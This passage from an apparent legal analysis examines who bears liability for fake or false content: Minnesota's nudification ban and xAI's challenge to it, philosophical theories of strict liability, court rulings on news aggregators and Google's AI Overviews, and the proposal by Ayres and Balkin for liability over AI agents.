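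The state answered the point about fault less directly. It did not deny that the law lacks a knowledge requirement, but pointed to xAI's own figures for 2026, which include 50,000 suspended accounts, more than 70,000 reports to the national centre for missing and exploited children, and 244 arrests. The state argued that a company that can count illegal uses this precisely cannot claim ignorance of them. This argument is strong against xAI but weak against a small developer with no such records, to whom the same law applies. The figures could also be evidence that xAI was enforcing its rules.

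Minnesota also argued for acting at the source, because removal laws help only after somebody has seen the image, more than half of victims don't know who made it, and the injury starts when the image is made. Its brief cites *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), in which the Supreme Court observed that suing the distributor of file-sharing software may be the only practical remedy when millions of people misuse it. The case is less helpful on fault, because the Court held Grokster's makers liable for deliberately promoting infringement.

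The US Justice Department filed a statement on Minnesota's nudify ban on 18 August, according to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026). The department took no position on whether the judge should block the law, but argued that it goes further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry.

### What xAI changed, and what the courts decided

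Minnesota's nudification law led xAI to change Grok before any court had ruled on the law's merits. According to *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026), xAI disabled nudification for users in Minnesota, added restrictions specific to the state, and reported over 10% more moderation of image-editing prompts from there. This is some of the best available evidence that strict liability changes behaviour, but it may also be evidence of over-removal, because the figure does not separate attempts to undress people from harmless edits. A researcher would need a sample of the blocked prompts to tell them apart.

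On 29 July, nearly three months after the governor signed Minnesota's AI nudification ban, xAI asked for a temporary restraining order against it. Judge Donovan Frank refused on 31 July, reasoning that the delay suggested the harm was not immediate (Frank, *Order*, 2026). On 4 September he also refused a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked the law during the lawsuit. He found that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State", according to the attorney general's release (*Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026), but called the constitutional issues "complex" and left them for later (MPR News, *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection*, 2026). He then declined to suspend the law during an appeal (Miller, *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal*, 2026).

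xAI succeeded at the next level. On 2 October the Eighth Circuit, the same appeals court that had turned down Kohls and Franson, blocked enforcement while it considers the appeal. Its order was a single sentence without reasons, according to Carmenaty (2026), in *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota’s AI “nudification” ban*. xAI had disputed the finding of delay and cited its "rigorous protections" against such images, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports. Judges who grant this kind of order usually think that the appeal has a fair chance, but nobody outside the court knows whether they were persuaded by the argument about fault, by the law's breadth, or by the short delay, which was far less than Franson's 16 months. The appeal was still undecided when Kosseff (2026) wrote *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define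 AI’s First Amendment* on 4 November, and no later ruling appears to have changed that.

### Why a tool provider is not a bookseller

A tool provider can avoid the forbidden material without inspecting everything else, which the bookseller in *Smith* could not do. xAI told the court that it can switch off the nudification feature selectively, and it did so in one state. It also sees the prompt and the original photograph. A relay receives a finished file and may be unable to block it without taking down the whole page.

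The company's advantage is limited because a filter that blocks nudification will also block some medical or artistic edits, and xAI says it cannot stop every user who works around its safeguards. A strictly liable provider may therefore still suppress lawful images, but it would probably lose a smaller share of its business than a news page that dropped all unverified footage. Minnesota's main constitutional argument, that it regulates the function of a tool, also could not defend a law on passing on content. Newspapers and broadcasters choose videos and show them to the public, and the First Amendment plainly protects that.

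If the Eighth Circuit upholds Minnesota's law on the state's theory, *Smith* and *Gertz* would therefore still apply to relays. If it instead rejects the law for requiring no fault, a similar law against relays would be even harder to defend, since relays know less about what they pass on and have a stronger argument that they are speaking.

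## Is it fair to hold someone liable who could not have known?

American courts protect booksellers and newspapers mainly for the sake of readers, who would otherwise have less to read. A relay can also object on its own behalf that it checked what it could, the clip looked genuine, and it now has to pay for somebody else's fraud. That might be unjust even if readers lost nothing. But the woman in the clip could not have stopped it either, and if the relay does not pay for the damage, she bears it.

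Philosophers of law have argued over losses like this for decades, mostly using burst reservoirs, stray animals and storm-damaged docks as examples. Some of their theories treat a private person who shares one clip with friends differently from a company that relays a million clips a month.

### Hart's case for excuses

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in *Legal Responsibility and Excuses*, asked why modern legal systems generally refuse to punish people for serious crimes they committed by mistake or accident. He rejected the common answer that such people have done nothing morally wrong, because it seems fair to punish people who deliberately commit the many offences that have little to do with morality, such as breaking a state monopoly on road transport.

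Jeremy Bentham argued that punishing people who could not have known is useless, since a threat cannot influence someone who does not know they are breaking the law. Hart objected that a law that accepted no excuses might still deter other people, who now break it deliberately and hope to pass off the act as a mistake. This is a realistic worry with synthetic content, because a page owner who knew that a clip was fake can always claim to have been fooled. Hart would keep the excuse anyway, because he thought excuses protect the individual against the rest of society, and that people should have this protection even if it makes the law less effective.

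Hart described law as a "choosing system", in which people can find out roughly what legal consequences an act will have and then decide whether to do it. Excuses let people predict whether the state will punish them, and make the outcome depend partly on their own choices. Anyone the state does punish has at least had the satisfaction of doing what they wanted. Without excuses, Hart wrote, someone could go to jail for accidentally colliding with a stranger. Nayfeld, in *Criminal Responsibility*, sums up Hart's rule as allowing punishment only of people who broke the law, had certain capacities and had a fair opportunity to obey.

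Someone who forwards one convincing clip has no such opportunity. They chose to forward the video without knowing it was fake, and they gained very little from it. A ban with no excuses would hold them liable for breaking a rule when they had no way to tell they were breaking it.

### Knowing the risk without knowing the item

A company that relays a million clips a month could roughly predict what it would owe under strict liability, even though it cannot tell which clips are fake. Suppose that one clip in 100 is fake and each fake does $500 of harm. The company will relay about 10,000 fakes a month and owe about $5 million. If the fakes turn up independently of one another, its bill will be within about $100,000 of that, or 2%, in 19 months out of 20. A private person who passes on one clip has a 99% chance of owing nothing and a 1% chance of owing $500. Real harm varies much more from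 one fake to the next, which would make the company's bill harder to predict, but the private person's would still be far less predictable.

The legal philosopher John Gardner accepts Hart's objection but thinks it has less force in claims for damages. In *Some Rule-of-Law Anxieties about Strict Liability in Private Law* (2014), he answers critics who say that strict liability demands the impossible. He argues that people can nearly always avoid the harm but lack a way to make sure they do. They can often make sure earlier, by staying out of the activity. For example, anyone who does not want to be strictly liable for blasting damage can stay out of the blasting business.

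This reply works only if the law attaches liability to a definite activity that people know they are engaged in and could avoid. Running a business that republishes strangers' videos is such an activity, but sharing things with other people hardly is, because giving it up would mean withdrawing from much ordinary conversation. Gardner (2001), in *Obligations and Outcomes in the Law of Torts*, quotes the legal theorist Alan Brudner's objection that all action carries some risk of injury, so strict liability would leave nobody with a right to act. The objection is strong against a rule for everyone who forwards a clip, but weak against a rule for businesses that republish more than a stated volume.

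Gardner also points out that a civil court has to leave the loss with somebody. If it excuses someone who passed on the content, the victim bears the whole loss, whereas acquitting a criminal defendant does not shift the punishment to the victim. *Moral and Legal Responsibility* (1990), a dissertation on product liability, extends Hart's objection to damages, arguing that unpredictable liability fails to respect people as choosing beings. But the woman in the fake video is also a choosing being, and she had no choice about the harm. Negligence is not very predictable either, since, as Gardner observes, much of it amounts to telling people to be reasonable.

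### Responsibility without blame

Tony Honoré thought that people are responsible for much more than they can be blamed for. In his example from *Being Responsible and Being a Victim of Circumstance* (Honoré, 1998), someone who unavoidably trips another person has done nothing wrong, but should still apologise, help them up and, if necessary, take them for treatment. Acting partly means taking a chance on how things turn out, and people who take the credit when things go well cannot disown the result when they go badly. Honoré calls this "taking the rough with the smooth". Whoever controls a situation they may gain from is entitled to the gains, but must accept the risk of corresponding losses.

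The company fits this principle well, because it keeps the advertising revenue and the reputation when an unverified clip turns out to be a scoop. It did not make the clips, but Honoré notes that sellers are responsible for goods that someone else made. A private person who forwarded a fake is responsible too, but may only have to delete it, apologise and tell everyone who received it. Honoré treats legal liability as narrower than responsibility, and says that an apology may sometimes be all that is due. Adams (2014), in *No Fault Responsibility For Outcomes*, similarly defends a responsibility for outcomes that need not justify blame or punishment.

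A sceptic can still ask why the victim's loss counts as part of the company's "rough". When a clip turns out to be fake, the company suffers some embarrassment, but someone else loses the $500. Honoré's principle does not quite explain why the company should bear that loss.

Richard Epstein's 1973 article *A Theory of Strict Liability* argues that people should be liable for harm because they caused it, even if they acted sensibly. Epstein discussed *Vincent v. Lake Erie* (1910), in which a captain sensibly kept his ship tied to a dock during a storm and the ship did $500 of damage to the dock. If the shipping company had owned the dock, Epstein argued, it would have borne the damage as the price of saving its ship, so it should not escape that cost because someone else owned the dock. By the same reasoning, an editor who runs a doubtful clip should be liable if it is false, because the editor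 would have borne all the harm if the clip had accused them.

On this theory it doesn't matter how reasonable the conduct was, although the defendant may have a defence, such as that the victim was trespassing. *The Economics of Strict Liability*, a summary of similar work by the economist Mario Rizzo, describes this simplicity as an advantage because courts would not have to decide what was foreseeable, but that argument will be less persuasive to a relay that could not have foreseen the harm.

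Epstein's causal patterns are also mostly physical: hitting people, frightening them, forcing them to do something, or creating a dangerous condition. A fake video causes harm through what viewers believe and then do, and it may reach them from 40 pages at once. In *Toward a General Theory of Tort Law*, Epstein argues that a rigorous idea of causation is workable, but relayed content would be a hard test of it. His theory also treats companies and private people alike. Each would pay for whatever harm they caused, which for one forwarded message is usually almost nothing but occasionally ruinous.

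### Risks that other people do not impose in return

George Fletcher's *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972) starts from the idea that everyone has a right to roughly equal security. People have to put up with the risks that everybody imposes on everybody else, but someone hurt by a greater or different risk than they imposed in return is entitled to compensation. Two pilots flying near each other impose the same risk of collision, so neither is liable to the other without fault. A pilot who crashes into a house is liable even without fault, because homeowners pose no danger to aircraft.

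Most people who share clips are like the two pilots, because each occasionally passes on something false about somebody else and may one day be the subject of something false. But a company that relays a million clips a month endangers thousands of people who could never do it comparable harm. Some private sharing also fails Fletcher's test. When pupils pass around sexual fakes, for example, the risk falls mostly on girls, because such fakes mostly show women and girls.

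Fletcher allows an excuse of "unavoidable ignorance" even for one-sided risks. In *Smith v. Lampe*, a man sounded his horn in dense fog to warn a tug that seemed to be heading for the shore. The captain had been expecting a signal to guide him into port, steered toward the horn and ran aground. The man was not liable, because nobody could have expected him to know about the arrangement. Someone who forwards a video with nothing suspicious about it has much the same excuse.

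The company cannot easily use ignorance as an excuse. Fletcher remarks that this excuse seldom comes up with blasting or crop dusting, because people who do these things know the risks. The company is more like the blaster than the man with the horn, because it knows that about 10,000 of its clips are fake, even though it does not know which ones.

The excuse frees the person who caused the harm from liability, but in Fletcher's view it does not cancel the victim's claim to security. He suggests such victims might have priority in a social insurance scheme. This is a moral argument for the compensation fund discussed earlier.

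Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, finds no compelling moral reason for Fletcher's test, and argues that it matters more who could have avoided the risk and who benefits from the activity. A charity that publishes unverified footage from a war imposes a one-sided risk on the people it shows, so Fletcher would make it liable unless it had an excuse. But the charity earns nothing, and many of the benefits go to the people under attack, so Slavny's considerations count in its favour. The two approaches agree about the company, since it takes the profit and could leave the business, whereas the people in the videos could do nothing.

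### Cotton and banknotes

Courts have long dealt with goods whose origin a dealer cannot verify. A swindler sells something to an honest dealer, who sells it on, and by the time the owner traces it the swindler has vanished. The owner and the dealer are both innocent, but one of them has to bear the loss.

In *Hollins v Fowler* (1875), a swindler obtained cotton from its owners by pretending to buy it for a client. He sold it to Hollins, a firm of Liverpool brokers, which passed it on to a manufacturer at cost plus a commission. Hollins had suspected nothing and earned only the commission, but the House of Lords made the firm pay the owners the full value of the cotton. Justice Blackburn, who advised the Lords, thought that carriers and warehouse keepers who only moved or stored such goods in good faith would have an excuse. The news page resembles Hollins because it picks a clip and passes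 it on for a small gain, while a platform that stores users' uploads is more like the warehouse keeper.

*Miller v Race* (1758) had the opposite outcome. Robbers took a banknote for £21 10s from the mail, and the next day an innkeeper called Miller accepted it in the ordinary course of business. When Miller presented it at the Bank of England, a clerk called Race refused to pay it or give it back, because the owner had stopped payment. The court ruled for Miller. Lord Mansfield reasoned that people treat banknotes as money, and that trade would suffer if anyone who took one honestly could lose it to an earlier owner.

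Online content circulates more like banknotes than like cotton, because it passes quickly between people who know nothing about its origin, and public debate would suffer if each of them had to find out. But a stolen banknote is worth its face value whatever its history, while a clip of a politician taking a bribe is worth watching mainly because it is a real recording. Miller's note was also genuine, and someone left with a counterfeit gets no such protection.

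The cotton rule is also an imperfect fit. Hollins knew what the cotton cost, so it knew roughly the most it could owe, but the operator of a page that relays a clip does not know the most they could owe.

The better comparison depends on the content. Consent to a sexual image works rather like ownership, because anyone who posts the image without the permission of the person shown has no right to do so. A relay can tell from the picture itself that it needs permission, so making an ignorant relay pay is no harsher than the cotton rule. A news clip usually has no equivalent person to ask, and the public has a greater interest in its circulation, so the case for protecting an honest relay is stronger.

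Courts have also disagreed about how careful an honest holder has to be. In *Gill v Cubitt* (1824), a broker bought a stolen bill of exchange, a kind of tradable payment order, from a man whose name he did not know, without asking any questions. He lost his claim on it because he had not been careful enough. By *Goodman v Harvey* (1836), the English courts had abandoned that standard and asked only whether the holder had been honest. American law now similarly protects a stockbroker who innocently sells stolen securities for a customer, but an auctioneer who innocently sells a stolen painting generally still has to pay its owner.

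The law is often more lenient where dealers handle large volumes of interchangeable things. Fletcher's idea helps to explain why that leniency shouldn't favour a company with a million clips over a newsroom that chooses one. The man who lost his banknote in the mail also used banknotes, so he gained from the rule that let them pass freely, whereas the woman in a fake video may gain nothing from the free circulation of clips about her.

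### The blameless user

Copyright already imposes something close to strict liability on people who cannot check whether they are infringing. An AI model may produce a picture that closely resembles a copyrighted one in its training data, and the user may publish it without having seen the original. In *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, Cohen (2026) argues that holding users liable for every such copy is "neither just nor effective". Users have no feasible general way to tell whether an output infringes, and punishment cannot make them avoid what they cannot control.

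Hart would agree that it is unjust to hold someone liable who could not have known. But anyone who calls such liability ineffective repeats Bentham's mistake, because a rule without excuses also applies to people who only pretend not to have known. They also overlook the decision to use the model at all. Cohen mentions that an author who cannot accept the risk can do without the model.

Cohen considers users blameless if a model leads them to reproduce a copyrighted work that they would almost never have reproduced in a "clean room". In this imaginary setting, the model has learned nothing from the work or from anything derived from it. Cohen proves that blameless users have some protection if the provider trains the model with differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any one item can influence the result, and if no two items in the training data derive from the same copyrighted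 work.

The guarantee weakens as the data grows. Suppose the data draws on 200,000 copyrighted works, and the parameter ε, which sets how much influence one item can have, is 5. Someone with a one-in-a-billion chance of copying in the clean room then has a chance of up to about 3% of copying with the real model (*e*⁵ × 200,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000). This is a worst case, and Cohen expects the true risk to be much lower.

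Nobody can check afterwards whether a user was blameless, so Cohen proposes that the provider pay if the copied work appears too often in its training data, which experts can check. Otherwise the user gets no indemnity, so a careful but unlucky user could still have to pay. Cohen thinks it is feasible to get data clean enough for this rule when fine-tuning an existing model, but calls it hopeless at the scale needed to train a large one from scratch.

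Lawmakers could apply a rule similar to this one to relays and decide who pays based on a fact that experts can establish later, regardless of what anyone believed at the time. A tool provider could pay if it released the clip without a mark, and a platform could pay if its records show that it removed one. But Cohen's user knows which model produced the picture, while experts may be unable to establish either fact about an anonymous clip.

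### Damages and punishment

None of the arguments for strict liability overcomes Hart's objection to punishing people who are not at fault. Fletcher says that a one-sided risk entitles the victim to compensation but does not by itself justify criminal penalties. Relays can insure against damages, but Gardner notes that contracts to insure against criminal penalties are generally void. An editor who reasonably took a clip for genuine should therefore not go to prison, even if the company relays millions of clips and could have predicted that some would be fake. Small fines on companies are less troubling. Hart acknowledged that the law already imposes them for selling adulterated milk, though he regarded strict criminal liability as a sacrifice of principle.

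If damages cover only the victim's loss, the company has little reason to call liability unfair, because it can predict the cost, insure against it, or leave the business. Most of Hart's objection still applies to private persons, who can do none of these things without great inconvenience. Moving a loss from one blameless private person to another also adds legal fees and still leaves a blameless person bearing the loss.

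Awards larger than the loss are harder to defend. If the victim lost $500, Gardner's point that somebody has to bear the loss justifies at most $500 of the NO FAKES Act's $5,000 minimum for individuals. The other $4,500 is closer to punishment and should require fault.

The usual economic reason for larger awards is to make up for victims who never sue. That seems fair when a company is paying for its own undetected fakes. But if one victim in ten sues and courts award ten times the loss, a private person who shared one clip would also be paying for the harm from nine others they never shared.

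## Automated feeds, aggregators and summaries

A company that relays a million clips a month cannot have someone look at each one. Its software collects items from suppliers, puts them in order and sometimes rewrites them. It follows steps that engineers set in advance, unlike AI agents, which choose their own. When such a system passes on a fake, the operator can truthfully say that none of its staff had seen it, and courts have begun to decide whether that excuses the operator.

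### Carrying, ranking and rewriting

An automated system can pass on an item unchanged, select and rank items, or rewrite them into something new. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026) distinguish ranking from generating in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, though one system may do both. Google's search page shows extracts from other sites, ranks them, and often adds an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, at the top.

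Operators usually have less legal protection when they rank content than when they only carry it, and least when they rewrite it, because more of what readers see then comes from the operator. If a portal carries a false article unchanged, the victim can still sue its author, but if a summary contains a false claim that appears in none of its sources, the victim can sue only the operator. The operator can also check a summary against its sources, whereas it usually can't check a supplier's article against the facts.

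In the US, Section 230 protects a service from liability only for information that others provide, and anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information counts as a provider of it. A service is therefore protected when it carries someone else's article, but probably not when it writes a new one.

Courts disagree about whether platforms are immune from liability when their algorithms rank other people's posts. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), a federal appeals court held that Facebook kept its immunity even though its algorithms chose which posts to show to whom. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects platforms' choices about how to arrange other people's posts. The ruling helps platforms resist government rules on ranking, but it also suggests that a ranked feed is the platform's own expression. Another appeals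 court drew that conclusion a few weeks later in *Anderson v. TikTok*, and refused TikTok immunity for recommending a dangerous "challenge" video to a ten-year-old girl, who died attempting the challenge.

Two rulings in 2026 also went against platforms. A California judge tentatively refused to dismiss the state's claims that TikTok's features are addictive (Bloomberg Law's *California's TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge*, 2026). In August the Ninth Circuit rejected Meta's and TikTok's claims to immunity from similar suits (Ars Technica's *Meta can't stop states' $1.4 trillion lawsuit from going to trial*, 2026). These suits are about how feeds keep people scrolling, so they only indirectly help someone defamed by a feed.

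### Dave Fanning's photograph

On 11 October 2023 BNN Breaking, a Hong Kong news site, published an article about an Irish broadcaster on trial for alleged sexual misconduct. The article carried a photograph of Dave Fanning, a well-known presenter at the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, but the man on trial was someone else, who was later cleared. Microsoft's news portal MSN allegedly republished the article the same day. According to RTÉ, the article was taken down the next day.

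Fanning sued BNN and Microsoft for defamation. *RTÉ's Dave Fanning initiates defamation case after his photo appeared in article* (Irish Times, 2024) reports that his lawyers asked the High Court in January 2024 for permission to serve the papers on BNN abroad. No judgment or settlement seems to have become public since.

Nobody has established that AI was involved in the case, though commentators often cite it as an example of AI defamation. The Journal reports only that Fanning's solicitors believed an AI program for aggregating stories might have malfunctioned. An employee who picked the wrong photograph would have produced the same page. The photograph was genuine, so a detector for synthetic images would not have flagged it.

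If the claim is right, Microsoft only carried the article. Under strict liability it would still owe damages. Under a knowledge rule it would probably owe nothing if it removed the article promptly once it learned of the mistake. Irish law has a defence of innocent publication, which depends partly on reasonable care, so a court might ask why MSN took news from BNN at all. The wire-service defence would raise the same question, because it covers only reputable agencies.

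According to the article, legal restrictions also prevented publication of the accused man's name, yet the article appeared with a recognisable face. An attentive editor would have questioned this without knowing anything about BNN or AI.

### The Kiel company register case

A German business-information portal used software to extract data from compulsory public notices and answer users' searches. The portal wrongly reported that a company lacked assets, which could damage the company's standing with customers and lenders. In February 2024 the regional court in Kiel held the portal's operator directly responsible, according to the law firm Schulte's *Legal monitoring* (2024).

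The operator argued that it had taken no part in an automatic process. The court rejected this, finding that the operator had deliberately used faulty software, and had presented the data as its own and accepted responsibility for it. The first reason applies to anyone who automates, but the second limits the ruling, since a portal that clearly credited each item to an outside supplier would have a better argument.

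### Google's AI Overviews in Munich

The most detailed ruling so far came from the Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), on 28 May 2026. A publishing house and its subsidiary had found that Google's autocomplete suggested the German word for "scam" after the publisher's name. In January, accepting the suggestion produced an AI Overview that began with a yes. It linked the publishers to unrelated companies and described them as luring customers into subscriptions and frequently changing names. The main source it cited was a law firm's warning about another business, and the warning mentioned neither publisher.

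The court treated the claims in Google's AI overview as Google's own. The overview had its own wording and structure, and it made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google had also introduced the AI and was the only party that could influence its algorithms. The court therefore rejected Google's argument that it only displayed other people's information and had to act only after learning of an obvious violation.

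Earlier rulings had held that search engines did not have to check the pages they list, because people could hardly use the internet without search engines. The Munich judges thought this reason did not apply to AI overviews, because a list of links already lets people find what they need. They added that if Google had to act only on obvious violations, some victims would have no remedy, since the owners of the linked pages had never made the false claims.

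Google also argued that users know they should check AI answers against the links. The court compared the overview to a newspaper's front page, where a publisher is liable for a headline that people can understand on its own, even if the article inside corrects it. The court added that an overview would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

The court ordered Google to stop, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It refused two requests. One concerned a claim that the publishers worked with a debt collector, which the court did not consider damaging enough to make Google prove it. The other concerned an accusation that readers might infer but that the text did not state.

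Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, concludes that any company that puts a generative system between itself and the public is now responsible for what the system produces. That goes further than the ruling. German courts can order someone to stop a violation without finding fault, but a claim for damages normally requires intent or negligence. The order therefore doesn't establish that Google would have to pay for the publishers' losses. The judges left open whether a duty to check should begin only with a complaint, because the publishers had complained. Google said it would appeal, according to Connor of Deutsche Welle.

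### Other German rulings

Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair-competition claims over AI search results. According to *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by the law firm Grünecker, the judges thought users see such summaries as drawn from other websites, with the search company providing only the technical framework. The firm prefers this view and warns that the Munich approach could lead companies to suppress too much.

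The Berlin reasoning works well for a summary that accurately condenses a false article. It is much less convincing when the false claim appears in no source, as in Munich, because users who assume the claim came from another website are mistaken.

Other rulings fall between these two. A Frankfurt court accepted in 2025 that a false overview could in principle support a claim against Google, but rejected this one because the context corrected the error (heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI*). A Hamburg court barred xAI from spreading a false statement its chatbot Grok had posted about the campaign group Campact (Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI*).

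A German appeal court in Hamm left the least room for a defence based on care. A company's chatbot had falsely attributed specialist titles to its managing directors, who were doctors. According to the law firm CMS, the court held the company responsible and said this would be so even if it had programmed the chatbot only with correct data. The case was about misleading advertising, and the Federal Court of Justice may still review it.

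### American cases on AI summaries

American victims have done worse so far, although there was one important ruling in 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (2025) reports that most early suits over false AI statements ended in dismissal or quiet settlement. In the best-known suit, a Georgia judge ruled against the radio host Mark Walters, partly because the journalist who received ChatGPT's false answer about him had not believed it.

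In *Starbuck v. Google*, the Delaware Superior Court refused on 24 July 2026 to dismiss a suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck. Google's Bard chatbot had allegedly produced false accusations of sexual assault against him and linked him to a white supremacist. Judge Meghan Adams said the case opened "a new frontier for defamation law" (Claims Journal, 2026). Starbuck still has to prove his claims, and the case concerns a chatbot's answers, which are similar to search summaries but not the same.

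Two other suits concern AI Overviews. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued over overviews that falsely reported that the state's attorney general had sued it. According to Mealey's (2026), Google argued in an Illinois case in January 2026 that its overviews could not defame anyone because it tells users in disclaimers not to treat them as fact. The Munich court had found no such warning in the overview it examined. Even with a warning, Google's argument is hard to reconcile with placing the overview above every other result.

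No American appeals court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers AI summaries. One early ruling, *Bouck*, points against immunity but does not bind other courts. In *Bouck Could Make It Easier to Sue Tech Companies*, Baran, Kim and Halberstadter (2026) discuss the possibility that a platform becomes a creator of advertisements when it gives advertisers generative tools to make them.

If Section 230 does not apply, a victim still has to prove fault under the constitutional rules. Bloomberg Law expects courts to ask whether the company was reckless in designing or deploying the model, or in failing to correct errors after a complaint.

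### Can an operator be mistaken about an item nobody read?

Justice Dixon's reasonable-mistake defence requires an actual belief that the facts were innocent. At an automated portal, nobody believes anything about a particular item. Critics of automation conclude that an operator who stops having people read the items loses the defence. They have a good argument from incentives. If one portal's editor carelessly approves a fake, and another portal that has dismissed its editors carries the same fake, it would be perverse if only the first portal had to pay.

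Defenders of automation reply that an operator can reasonably hold a belief about a whole class of items, for example that a certain agency's pictures are nearly always genuine. Canada's due-diligence defence already judges organisations by their systems. Human reviewers might add little, since viewers in the DF26 experiment could hardly tell the most convincing fakes from genuine clips. An operator that hired people to watch every clip could end up blocking thousands of real ones while gaining very little protection.

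But judging only the design would be hard on victims like Fanning. A system can be right 9,999 times in 10,000 and still attach the wrong man's face to a story about child abuse. If a good average is enough to avoid liability, the person harmed by the exception gets no compensation. The operator also holds most of the evidence about the design.

A court could combine the two approaches by holding an automated operator to what an attentive reader would have noticed. The contradiction in the BNN article would then count against MSN even if nobody had read it. A convincing synthetic video that gave no cause for suspicion would not count against the operator, and the court would turn to the system's design. An operator therefore could not reduce its liability by removing human readers. The rule need not be expensive, because software can now check articles for contradictions, and a company that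 already pays for a model to rewrite articles would have a weak objection to paying for one to check them.

The defence is even weaker when an operator's automated summary adds a false claim, because the operator was then mistaken about its own product rather than somebody else's work. An operator that publishes such summaries without human review also cannot use the AI Act's labelling exemption for text that a person has reviewed.

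### What a careful operator would do

| Stage | Reasonable precautions | Where they would have mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing sources | Find out who runs each source, check its record, and ask it to cover losses | MSN's use of BNN |
| Taking in items | Preserve labels and provenance data, and scan for contradictions | The face beside a story about an unnamed man |
| Ranking | Keep accusations from untested sources out of prominent places until someone has checked them | Any false accusation on a front page |
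| Rewriting | Leave out an accusation unless a source makes it about the same person or company | Munich, and probably Kiel |
| Complaints | Provide an address that works, and compare the disputed text with its sources | Google's reply to the publishers |
| Withdrawal | Remove all copies, tell other sites that took the item, and test whether the claim comes back | Munich and Wolf River |

An operator can do most about fakes it cannot detect when it chooses its sources, because complaints, corrections or the original footage may have turned up by the time an item is a few months old. In the earlier example, 1.8% of the items in one of the news page's feeds are fake, compared with 0.2% in the other. If its staff investigate 300 old items from each feed at $20 an item, the total cost is $12,000. Assuming they can identify every fake among those items, a rule of dropping any feed with three or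 more would remove the bad feed about 91% of the time and the good one about 2% of the time. Dropping the bad feed costs the page $20,000 a month in earnings and spares its victims $45,000.

An item's ranking affects how much checking is worthwhile. Suppose an unverified accusation would do an average of $1 of harm if 200 people saw it, and harm rises in proportion to the audience. On a front page with 100,000 readers, the expected harm is $500. A $20 telephone call with a one-in-four chance of exposing a false accusation would prevent an average of 25 cents of harm with 200 readers and $125 with 100,000. A careful operator would therefore make the call before its software promotes the item, even if it let the item appear unchecked lower down.

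The most useful check for summaries is the one the Munich court described, comparing each claim with the pages the summary draws on. The operator need not check every search with equal care, but a company's name followed by the word "scam" is an obvious case for extra care. If the system finds no source that makes the accusation, it can show only the links. Bloomberg Law also recommends human review on sensitive subjects such as crime and health. That is realistic for a news site that publishes a few hundred summaries a day, but not for a search engine that generates them on demand.

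Operators should also keep a record of what their systems showed. DeVerna and colleagues describe a man who was hospitalised after replacing table salt with sodium bromide on ChatGPT's advice, and whose doctors could never recover the exact answer. In Munich, Google disputed that the January overviews had appeared, and the publishers relied on copies that someone had emailed at the time. A log of each search, summary and source would settle such disputes. Because it would give victims evidence, some operators may prefer not to keep one unless courts hold its absence against them.

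The Munich case shows how slowly complaints can move. The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints at that email address and referred them to an online form, which they used. On 10 February a search still produced a similar overview, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. By comparison, the TAKE IT DOWN Act gives a platform 48 hours to remove content after it receives a valid request.

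Withdrawing a generated claim is harder than deleting an article, because the system may produce the claim again in different words. By the time of the Munich judgment, Google's overviews had changed and warned readers not to confuse the publishers with the dubious company. The court still issued the order, because nobody could rule out that the algorithms would repeat the accusations. Google told reporters that it had acted quickly to fix the error about Wolf River, but PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that a search on 11 November 2025 still produced the claim about the attorney general's lawsuit. A careful operator would run the search many times in different wordings before telling a victim that it has corrected an error, and would repeat the test after each change to the model.

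## Chains of AI agents

Automated feeds follow steps that engineers set in advance, but an AI agent works from a goal. The owner of the news page could tell an agent to find and publish the best local stories every morning. The agent would decide what to search for, which sources to open, how to rewrite the stories and when to post them. It might also hand parts of the job to agents that other companies run. An agentic pipeline is a chain of agents that works like this, with little or no human review of each item.

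When a pipeline publishes a fake, the page's owner can say that she never saw the item, chose the source or approved a rule that selected it, and the other companies in the chain can say much the same.

### Who answers for an agent

A victim cannot sue an AI agent, because the law treats it as property. She has to find a person or company to sue. Many of the rules she might use depend on what the defendant intended or knew, but the law does not recognise an agent as having intentions, and the people who run it usually know nothing about the particular content it passed on.

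*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) proposes that courts stop looking for a state of mind in such cases. Courts would instead hold the people who design, use or host AI systems to objective standards of conduct, as they already do when they ask what a reasonable person would have done. The standard could be reasonable care, strict liability or, for an agent doing a trustee's work, the highest level of care.

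Under this approach, a company would be liable for what an agent does on its behalf, much as an employer is liable for what an employee does. It would also be liable for training or supervising an agent carelessly, and for hosting one that a reasonable person would know to be dangerous. Ayres and Balkin's general principle is that nobody should owe a lower duty of care because they replaced a human with an agent. Contract law in Connecticut already works like this, since two companies' software can make a binding contract that no person at either company knew about.

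The proposal would change the law most where carelessness is not enough for liability today. An American editor who runs a false clip about a senator is liable only if the editor knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Ayres and Balkin would ask only whether the people behind an AI system had acted reasonably. The people behind a page run by an AI agent could then be liable for a careless mistake when a human editor would not be. Ayres and Balkin argue that the lenient rule exists to stop people from censoring themselves out of fear, which software does not do.

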